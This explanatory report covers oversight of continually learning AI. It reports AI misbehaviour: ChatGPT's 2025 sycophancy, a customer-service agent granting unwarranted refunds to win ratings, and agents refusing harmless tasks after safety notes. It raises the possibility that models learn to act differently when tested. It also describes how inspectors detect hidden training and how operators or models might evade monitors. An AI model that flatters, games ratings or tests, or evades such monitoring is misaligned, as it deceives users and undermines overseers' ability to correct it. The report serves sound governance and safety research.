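An operator could send the regulator a correct fingerprint and then answer customers with a different model. To check for this, an inspector can repeat some of the declared work:

1. The operator logs each request, the answer and the checkpoint that produced it, including any random choices the program made.
2. The inspector picks a sample that the operator couldn't predict.
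3. On a machine the inspector trusts, the model with the declared weights answers the same requests.
4. If the answers agree, allowing for rounding, the declared model probably produced the originals.

Repeating the declared work also helps an inspector look for hidden computation. It shows how much computation the declared answers need, so the inspector can better estimate from the power draw how much is left for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports from related work that the limit on hidden computation is much tighter when an inspector can repeat the work.

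An inspector needs one copy of a frozen model's weights, but for a learning model needs the weights as they were at the moment of each answer. Saving a checkpoint of the 27-billion-weight model every five hours would take about 95 terabytes a year, which a large company can manage. Saving a daily adapter of 100 million weights for each of a million customers would take about 200 terabytes a day. The provider could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones from the training data, but it would need more computation and would have to keep the data for longer.

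A system that learns through notes would always pass this check if the log included the notes, however much its behaviour had changed, because its frozen weights would reproduce each answer exactly.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors may also be able to detect training from its effect on the chip. The clearest sign is a brief dip in the chip's power draw when the program updates the weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic speed does.

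Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, detected training from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can't falsify its readings through software, but the method requires physical access to the machine.

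*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. With nine readings taken one second apart, the method identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Anyone who controls the chip's software could falsify these readings, so the method needs hardware that protects and signs them before sending them to the inspector.

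Rahman and Tajdari also tested online learning, which they treated as a way of disguising training. A detector that had seen only ordinary examples recognised it 57% of the time. After learning from other kinds of disguised training, it recognised online learning every time. This is encouraging, though they tested only one form of online learning.

The overall accuracy is less impressive when training is rare, because the detector mistook about 3% of other work for training. If 1% of a fleet's readings came from training, roughly three out of four alarms would be false.

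Kimpson instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), then looked for anything that didn't resemble it. In tests on one H200, the detector caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, but the true rate is uncertain because the test included only half an hour of declared text generation.

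An alarm under Kimpson's method means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work also triggered it, as did a run that did all the computation of training but discarded every update. Measuring the current therefore can't show whether a model has learned anything that lasts. Anyone checking a system like TTT-Discover, which trains on a problem and may then discard the new weights, would have to check the weights separately.

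A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation whether training can be detected from a building's total power use. The detector looks for a rhythm that repeats about once a second as many chips compute and communicate together, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

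| Where the inspector measures | Main result | Hardest cases tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Nine models of chip, at most eight chips together |
| Power cables, using examples of training | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip, 17 language models |
| Power cables, using declared work only | All 188 hidden episodes found | The case that was hardest for the other chip-level methods wasn't tested | One chip, one small model |
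| Power meter for the building | At least 96% of undisguised runs found in five minutes | 87% of runs found within a day | Simulation |

In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the method of hiding training that worked best against the building's meter nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard. On single chips, detectors did worst with small adapter updates surrounded by a lot of inference. Honest learning for one customer could easily look like that, so a company's learning might be hard to detect even if the company isn't trying to hide it.

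The building's meter can also miss learning that takes up a small share of the load. In the simulation, the detector found training that made up as little as a fifth of the load. But it treated smaller training and fine-tuning jobs as background, and these made up about a tenth of the load even when there was no large run. The detector might therefore miss learning if a company used only 5% of a large inference fleet's time for it.

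A continuous recording can catch a 20-second update, but a five-second sample taken at a random moment would almost certainly miss one in a personal copy that trains once a day. Inspectors of learning systems would therefore need permanent sensors, whereas occasional visits might be enough to find a training run that lasts for months.

### When the rules allow learning

All these detectors are most useful when training on inference hardware is forbidden. If the operator has permission to train, the regulator learns nothing new when a detector correctly reports training.

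Kimpson's method looks easier to adapt, since the operator could declare the learning along with everything else. But when the recordings of declared work included training, the detector could miss hidden training, with no sign that it had stopped working. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording process and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves. These precautions work when the declared work contains no training. If learning is permitted, the inspector would need a detector to distinguish one kind of training from another, which Kimpson didn't test.

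Inspectors could perhaps still use measurements to enforce a limit on the amount of learning. Suppose the rules let a chip spend 5% of its time on updates. For a chip at that limit, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would report about 8%, because it mistakes some other work for training, but an inspector who knew the error rate could correct for it. The inspector might then detect that an operator had quietly increased training from 5% to 30%, though the measurement couldn't show what the model had learned.

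*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the physical difference between training and inference may shrink as the two kinds of computation converge. These detectors already cannot detect learning through notes in external memory, because a model writes and reads the notes through ordinary inference.

### Limits on the links between chips

A government could also require chips with restricted connections, so that small groups of them could serve customers but couldn't easily join a large training run. The idea depends on training sending far more data than serving does. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each sends out 40 kilobytes of text a second, while each full update of the 27-billion-weight model is 54 GB.

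Limiting the connection to one gigabit per second, the speed of an office internet connection, would make long full training runs impractical but barely slow the training of an adapter. To make each adapter update take an hour, the government would have to limit the connection to about 56 kilobytes per second, hardly more than the server needs to send its answers.

Limits on links are based on the assumption that serious training takes many chips working together. They would not stop a single server with eight H100s from fully training the 27-billion-weight model, because they would exempt the links inside the server, which large models also need for inference. Ansari adds that training methods needing less communication make each site harder to tell apart from one doing ordinary computing. Restricting links could still make it harder to turn a fleet of inference chips into one very large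 training cluster.

### What cloud companies can record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies help regulators by keeping records and checking what customers do with rented chips. Billing data are enough to classify the work roughly. Companies could also ask customers to declare their work, then compare the declarations with the records. The paper cites a study in which programs identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but the task was to distinguish between ten types of model, not to tell training from inference.

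A cloud company controls the machines it rents out, and the customer controls only the software it runs on the chips. Rahman and Tajdari's detector could therefore work for a cloud company without the special hardware that an outside inspector would need to check the cloud company itself.

A cloud company can track a training run that ends by recording a large booking, a start date and the total compute used. A system that keeps learning might run on the same rented hardware for years, with no change in the bill when training begins. The company would need to record training and inference separately, and keep a running total for each model rather than for each booking. If the customer trains in several clouds, someone would also have to combine the totals.

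Companies that sell access to their own models have more detailed records. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request. They could log each update to a customer's weights in much the same way, but a token count wouldn't show whether the company had trained on those tokens.

### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Ansari published a broader survey in September 2026 of how governments could oversee AI after release. It covers 20 mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven restrict it. They govern how people use a model, and few would detect a change in its weights. Ansari rated how ready each mechanism was, using product documents from the same four companies:

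| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis already in use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting requests |
| Near-term | 2 | Sealed hardware that reports which model it is running |
| Needs further research | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Power monitoring for each request |

A mechanism has a commercial basis if companies sell its underlying technology, but this does not guarantee that a regulator can rely on it. Ansari therefore also rated the 20 mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, from an ordinary user to a state that runs its own AI service. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources. Against a highly capable state operator, three were partly effective and the other 17 were inadequate.

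Such a state can run models on its own machines and avoid the companies whose records and controls most of the mechanisms depend on. The three mechanisms with partial ratings are sealed hardware, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

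Ansari also considered someone who retrains a model after release, which is the closest case to learning from use. Restraints that exist only in the weights may not survive retraining, but a separate filter or an account limit can survive if the person doesn't control the platform. Sealed hardware could reveal that different weights were running, but if learning were permitted, the regulator would again have to know which changes to expect.

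Most of the 15 ready mechanisms would work well enough for pooled learning and hosted personal weights if the company cooperates. They offer little protection against a hostile state or when the system runs on a private computer. International inspectors would need measurements that don't depend on the operator's word, such as those from a probe on the power cables. Researchers have so far tested such measurements only in laboratories and simulations.

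### The privacy cost

Inspecting learning from use may expose private conversations, including medical questions, legal problems and confidential work, while inspecting an ordinary training run mostly exposes a company's secrets. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it isn't clear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring to enforce the rules. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure to inspect individual versions of a model, which would mean looking closely at the people who shaped them.

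The checks differ greatly in how much they reveal about users. Power readings and weight fingerprints contain no conversations. A log of updates shows when and how much someone used the service, but not what they said. Checks that repeat answers or updates, or read a system's notes, require the text itself. The least intrusive checks can show that something has changed, but finding out what changed often requires the most intrusive ones.

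Sealed hardware could ease this conflict. The conversations and weights would go into a protected part of the machine, which would repeat the update and show the inspector only whether the result matched. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes similar ways for customers to prove facts about their work without handing over data or code. According to Ansari, the major AI companies don't yet offer this as a standard part of their model services. No law sets out how a regulator could demand it.

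Companies already keep some of this material. Ansari reports that Google logs requests and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, through its cloud service. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. An inspector could therefore sometimes use existing records, but giving a government access to them is a further intrusion. Repeating a year's updates would also require companies to keep conversations much longer.

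Inspecting a small random sample inside sealed hardware seems justified for pooled retraining, because one bad update can affect everyone. Separate weights affect fewer people and reveal more about each of them, so a regulator could start with logs and totals and request conversations only when it had a specific reason for concern.

The case for routine inspection is weakest on private machines. It would require monitoring software on millions of home computers, most of them running models that had learned only harmless things, such as their owners' habits. Anyone with something to hide could run a model without the software. Rahman and Tajdari point out that proposals for monitoring AI chips generally leave out consumer hardware.

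## Testing a system that keeps changing

Sensors and weight fingerprints can show that a system has learned something, but a regulator has to test its behaviour to find out whether it has become more dangerous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that an evaluation of a learning system becomes less reliable over time, since every conversation might change what the system knows or how it behaves.

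### How a test result goes out of date

The imaginary coding assistant no longer matched its test results because it had gained new abilities and refused less often. The Initiative adds that a system could also learn to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

The hardest change to discover would be the assistant learning to behave differently when tested. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, while a programmer in a hurry types half a sentence. If programmers reward the assistant for complying and evaluators reward it for refusing, it can learn to treat the two styles differently without anyone intending this. Repeating the January test in July would then give the same result, even though the assistant had changed for everyone else. The Initiative presents this as a possibility and cites no experiment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's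 voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, similarly warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

There is much more evidence about refusals.

### Refusals after harmless training

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained small, freely available models on three harmless tasks, one after another: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. After each task, they put 240 harmful requests to the model and counted how many it fulfilled. They tested all six possible orders of the tasks.

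| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before training | After three tasks (average of six orders) | Range across the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

Every model got worse in every order, but by very different amounts. When Llama learned science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4%. When it learned them last, its rate finished at 47.7% on average. Training only on code, in three batches, also raised the rate, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A tester therefore can't use a list of what a system learned to work out how much it has changed.

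Tests of ordinary performance would have missed the problem, because all the models learned their tasks about equally well whether or not the researchers did anything to protect refusals. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous also fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. Customers would have welcomed that, so a developer who tracked only customer satisfaction would have thought the model had improved.

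Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar decline in models that invent their own coding exercises and learn by solving them. They tested two such models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw safety decline gradually. For one self-trained model, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

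### Agents that learn from their own notes

A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that use websites or other tools to carry out tasks. The agents completed harmless tasks, saved notes on how they had done them, and looked up the three most relevant notes for each new task. When the researchers then tested them on harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

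Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, and all 21 rates rose, which makes the six-point rise for one model less likely to be chance. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then complied with 38% of the harmful web tasks, almost exactly its original rate, so the content of the notes caused the rise. Notes from successful tasks include how to get something done but not when to stop. Agents became less safe as they looked up more of these notes.

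Zhao and colleagues found that safety declined less when the agents also encountered harmful tasks and saved notes about refusing them. But the agents then began to refuse harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues measured a larger effect in a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

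They also simulated a customer service agent that learned from ratings, and tested it with ten questions every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to offer refunds because it believed they earned good ratings. The rating correctly showed that the customer liked the refund, but it misled the agent about what the company wanted. A monthly test can catch the slow decline that Shao and colleagues saw in models with retrained weights, but a single misleading reward can change an agent that learns by keeping notes between tests.

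In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues had a program search for the sequence of steps around a model that solved the most coding problems. The winning sequence asked the model for three answers and combined them. For harmful requests, the sequence tended to pick the most detailed answer, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Neither the weights nor any notes had changed, so a tester has to examine the whole product.

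Notes also make an agent's performance less predictable. Ye, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026) ran two note-taking methods three times each under identical conditions, on harmless web tasks in 12 subject areas. Results varied more between runs with notes than without them in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and subject area. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Small chance differences early on led to different notes, which led to different results later.

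The order of tasks mattered here too. With one of the methods, notes raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easy ones. A gain that small could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, notes lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. These figures measure competence, not safety. But they mean two copies of a product can turn out differently if they do the same tasks in a different order, so a test of one copy is weak evidence about another.

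### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' reactions. It released the version on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

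The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press after an answer. This reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not measure how much the new reward contributed.

OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release because users liked the model. The trial was poor evidence because it measured thumbs-up ratings and similar preferences, much the same thing that training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in it. Anyone testing a system that learns from users needs at least some measures that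 users' approval doesn't influence.

OpenAI trained the new version of ChatGPT, froze it and tested it before release, and the fault still reached the public. If a product instead updated itself from the same buttons every few hours, testers would have far less time to notice that something seemed wrong.

### Cases where safeguards held

Developers can prevent much of this damage by protecting refusals during training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples, some harmful and some harmless, into the training material for each task and compared two methods. One trained the model to give the refusals and helpful answers supplied with the examples. The other, called distillation, trained it to reproduce the original model's scores for each possible next token.

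With distillation, Llama fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than before training (4.9%) and refused harmless ones about as often. However, the method preserves a model's existing behavior, including its faults, so Mistral still fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. The supplied answers cut Mistral's rate to 1.0% but raised its refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous from 13.0% to 66.4%.

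An earlier paper, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), compared several continual-learning methods on three tasks and three model families, using both harmless and poisoned user data. The same kind of distillation preserved safety best, and the models still learned their tasks.

A much larger project also kept most of its safeguards. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the publisher Thomson Reuters retrained all the weights of two open models for work in law, tax and journalism. On adversarial safety tests, which the developers ran themselves, the smaller model scored 89.1, down from 89.2 before retraining, and the larger one scored 93.4, down from 95.9. The developers also chose the training material carefully and checked throughout for lost skills. Both would be harder if the models learned from a stream of customers' conversations.

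### Measuring drift from a reference checkpoint

Since some systems change a great deal and others hardly at all, a regulator needs a rule for deciding when an old test no longer counts. The Initiative suggests a drift limit: a deployed system may move only a certain distance from its evaluated state before someone has to evaluate it again. It acknowledges that nobody has a mature method for setting one. The experiments suggest how a developer could begin:

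1. Save the system that passed the full evaluation as the reference checkpoint, including any notes and the software around the model.
2. Choose what to measure. The list should cover the skills the system is meant to learn, skills it isn't meant to learn, and its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
3. Set a limit for each measure before learning begins. If the reference fulfils 1% of harmful requests, for example, the limit might be 2%.
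4. Give the current system a short test at regular intervals and compare the results with the reference.
5. Repeat the full evaluation when any measure passes its limit, and after a fixed time even if none does.

A developer should compare each version with the reference, not with the previous version, as with the "substantially modified" versions in the California and New York laws. A weekly rise of 0.1 percentage points in harmful compliance would add up to 5.2 points in a year. For the same reason, the developer should keep the first reference even after a new evaluation replaces it.

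Skills outside the training goal need to be measured separately because training can improve or weaken them. After the larger Thomson model was trained in law, tax and journalism, its score for handling long texts rose from 53.0 to 75.3, while its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected training to improve abilities outside their main focus. Another system might unexpectedly get better at finding security flaws.

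The number of weights that changed is a poor measure of drift, as Ling's edit of 16 numbers showed. A limit on changes in behaviour is better, but it covers only the behaviours that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's tests had no measure for flattery, so no limit could have caught it. The full evaluation at fixed times gives people a chance to look for problems that the existing measures don't cover.

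The right interval between tests depends on how the system stores what it learns. A developer could test a system with retrained weights after a set number of updates. An agent that keeps notes may need a test after a set number of tasks, and after an unusual event, such as a high rating for an action that broke company policy. Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps and found that most of the harm appeared early and did not go away.

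### How many prompts a test needs

A short test can easily miss a small rise in harmful behaviour. Suppose a tester wants a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). With harmful compliance at rate *p*₁ in the reference and *p*₂ in the current system, the number of different prompts for each checkpoint is roughly:

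n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts for each system. The tester would expect around 23 harmful answers from the reference and 46 from the current system. With 100 prompts each, the expected numbers would be one and two, and no one could distinguish that difference from chance.

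| Rise in harmful compliance | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 5.8% to 33.5% (Llama's average rise) | 30 |

The 240 prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used were plenty for the large changes they found. For a model that starts at 1%, the same test would reliably detect a rise only once the rate reached about 5.5%. It could miss a doubling to 2%, which could matter a lot in a product that receives thousands of harmful requests a day.

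Developers can save some effort by testing the reference thoroughly once. If they know its rate almost exactly, they need only about 1,000 prompts for each later checkpoint to detect the same rise from 1% to 2%.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of reporting a change, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Testing every version of a model that changed every five hours, or about 1,750 versions a year, would produce nearly 90 false alarms a year on a single measure. That is almost two a week, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

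A stricter standard reduces false alarms but takes more prompts. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests at about 5%, a tester could use a significance level of 0.25% for each test, which raises the number of prompts from 2,300 to about 4,400. The tester could instead repeat any test that shows a change, using new prompts, and act only if the second test shows it too. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 400 tests. The second test should use more prompts than the first, because a real rise also has to show up in both tests, which makes it easier to miss.

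Testing every personal copy is impractical. Giving 2,300 prompts to each of a million copies would take 2.3 billion prompts per round. A tester could examine a random sample instead, but if one copy in 1,000 had become dangerous, the sample would need about 3,000 copies to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works much better for finding a fault in the training method that affects most copies than for finding the few copies that individual users have made dangerous.

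### When companies test again

Current company rules mostly tie new tests to new models or to the calendar. Anthropic publishes a system card, which includes tests for dangerous abilities, each time it releases a model. Under the July 2026 version of its scaling policy, it also publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. Two events require an extra analysis of a particular model:

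- Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from AI acting against its developers' intentions or from automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

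Comparing new models with those Anthropic has already analysed helps with a system that keeps learning, because many small gains would eventually add up to a significant one. But the rule for public models is based on greater capability, so a model that had the same abilities and refused less often might not trigger it. That model might not be covered until the next Risk Report, which could be six months away. In six months, a model that changed every five hours would have had nearly 900 versions. The policy also doesn't specify whether each update to a learning model would count as a release.

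Anthropic has already found a shorter interval difficult. According to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush drawing out a model's full abilities. In the same log, Anthropic describes an earlier requirement for a safety margin, under which a test result was supposed to hold through a sixfold increase in scale, and says its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Setting a drift limit poses much the same difficulty, since the limit is a prediction of how much change is safe.

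In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks it runs before a launch: automatic tests, hands-on use by experts, safety evaluations and a small trial with users. After the flattery episode, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch and concluded that no launch is small. These changes would mean more tests for each update, but they still rely on updates arriving as separate launches.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider systems without such launches. They warn that a safe model that keeps learning could accidentally lose its safety training or be compromised by users who feed it corrupted data. They suggest monitoring after release, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. Their paper is a contribution to debate and doesn't commit the company to anything.

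### How tests leak into what the system learns

Testing more often takes more prompts and also gives a learning system more chances to learn from the tests. Suppose an evaluator asks the coding assistant for malware and marks its refusal as a good answer. If the next update uses that rating, the assistant becomes more likely to refuse that request and others worded like it. Its score improves, but it may respond to a casually worded version of the same request as it did before. An agent that keeps notes could save the evaluator's question and look up the expected answer next time.

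A developer can stop this direct leak by testing a copy of the current system with learning switched off, then deleting the copy and everything it recorded. The test questions never reach the version that serves users. This doesn't help if the system has already learned from ordinary use to recognise an evaluator's style, so testers should also write some prompts the way customers do.

Tests can also leak through the developer's choices. A test with 80% power misses a real rise in danger one time in five. If a developer keeps adjusting a failing checkpoint until one passes, and each of five attempts is equally dangerous, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.8⁵). Over hundreds of updates, this selection favours checkpoints that suit the test questions, even though the developer may be acting in good faith and no question ever appears in the training data.

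An outside evaluator can make it harder to tune a system to the test by keeping some questions secret, replacing those already used, and telling the developer only whether a checkpoint passed. But the developer then learns less about what to fix. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer use one set of questions as often as it likes and save a second set for the full evaluations.

### Watching the model's internal mechanisms

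The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a way to rely less on test questions. Interpretability researchers study which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. If they could identify the parts that produce refusals, a developer could check a list of them, which the Initiative imagines as 50 items long, after every update to see whether they were intact. This would take less work than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative admits that the tools for tracking these parts as a model learns don't exist yet.

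Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran an early test of the idea. They recorded a model's internal signals while it read 112 harmful and 112 harmless requests, averaged the signals for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting pattern, called the refusal direction, separates the two kinds of request. Earlier researchers had found that removing this pattern nearly eliminated refusals in 13 models.

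If the refusal direction were a good monitor, it would stay the same when a model stays safe and move when a model becomes dangerous. In the results below, a similarity of 1 means the direction hasn't moved. The figures are averages over three different task orders.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: similarity | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
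| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks with supplied safe answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks with distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks with both protections | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

The direction moved furthest in the models that learned from supplied safe answers, which became the safest. An alarm based on similarity would have given a stronger warning about them than about the models whose refusals had weakened. Behaviour could also change while the direction held steady. With both protections, Mistral's similarity stayed at 0.960 while its harmful compliance fell by 45 points.

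Llama's refusals seem to depend on a different internal mechanism after training with supplied answers. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model, but removing the trained model's new refusal direction eliminated only 6%. A monitor designed to track the old mechanism would have been measuring something the model no longer depended on.

This is evidence against one simple monitor, which tracks a single direction at one layer, and it comes from only two small models. A set of 50 well-chosen features might do better, and the study didn't examine whether internal changes come before changes in behaviour. For now, a developer could use such an easy measurement as a reason to run a behavioural test early, but not as a reason to skip one.

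If an agent learns through notes, the developer would have to monitor the model's internal signals while it is reading those notes. Some training methods deliberately hold the refusal direction in place. If a developer uses one of these, a stable refusal direction shows only that the method worked as designed, and an evaluator would need a different measurement to assess safety.

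## Authorising updates in advance and undoing bad ones

A regulator can't approve every update separately when a system changes each week. One alternative is to approve a change plan, in which the developer describes which updates it intends to make, how it will test them and when it will withdraw them. The developer can then make those updates without asking each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises such plans for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some systems that continue to learn.

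### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety normally has to apply to the FDA again. Congress created an exception in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

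- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. For each, the manufacturer states how often it will happen, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether all devices will change alike or each hospital's separately.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release. The manufacturer keeps test data away from the people who develop the model, and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one.
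- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the combined effect of them all.

The guidance illustrates the boundaries with invented devices, such as a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still catching nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained monitor passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it. But if the monitor can also predict instability before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to tell hospitals so, the manufacturer has to apply again because the plan had no tests for prediction.

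A manufacturer also departs from its plan if it makes a planned change in a way the plan doesn't allow. For example, a manufacturer that retrains software for recommending ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers, probably needs to submit a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized, and changing the plan generally requires another application.

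*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the targets that the original had met for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

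Few manufacturers have taken up the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports similar research covering 2023 to 2025, which called the low uptake a "missed opportunity". Experience with these plans is still limited compared with AI devices overall, for which *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations between 1995 and June 2026.

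It is unclear whether any authorised device learns without a person releasing each update. The FDA allows manufacturers to propose this, which it calls "continuous learning", but promises only to consider such plans and recommends discussing them with its staff first. In all of its worked examples, the manufacturer tests a planned change before releasing it, and no device updates itself. Fibresolve was a locked device that its developers retrained. The American plans therefore provide good evidence about approving a series of frozen versions in advance, but much less about systems that update themselves.

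### The European rule for systems that continue to learn

The AI Act has an equivalent for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing or as safety components of certain products. Before selling one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that a learning system makes after sale if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

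Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If an employer interviews only the applicants whom a hiring system ranks highly, for instance, the system gets no data on how the others would have done. Recital 155 presents monitoring after sale as a way to catch the risks of learning systems sooner.

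The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, left both provisions in place. Once the high-risk rules take effect, providers will also have to list the planned changes in the instructions for use and keep automatic logs for at least six months. The logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification.

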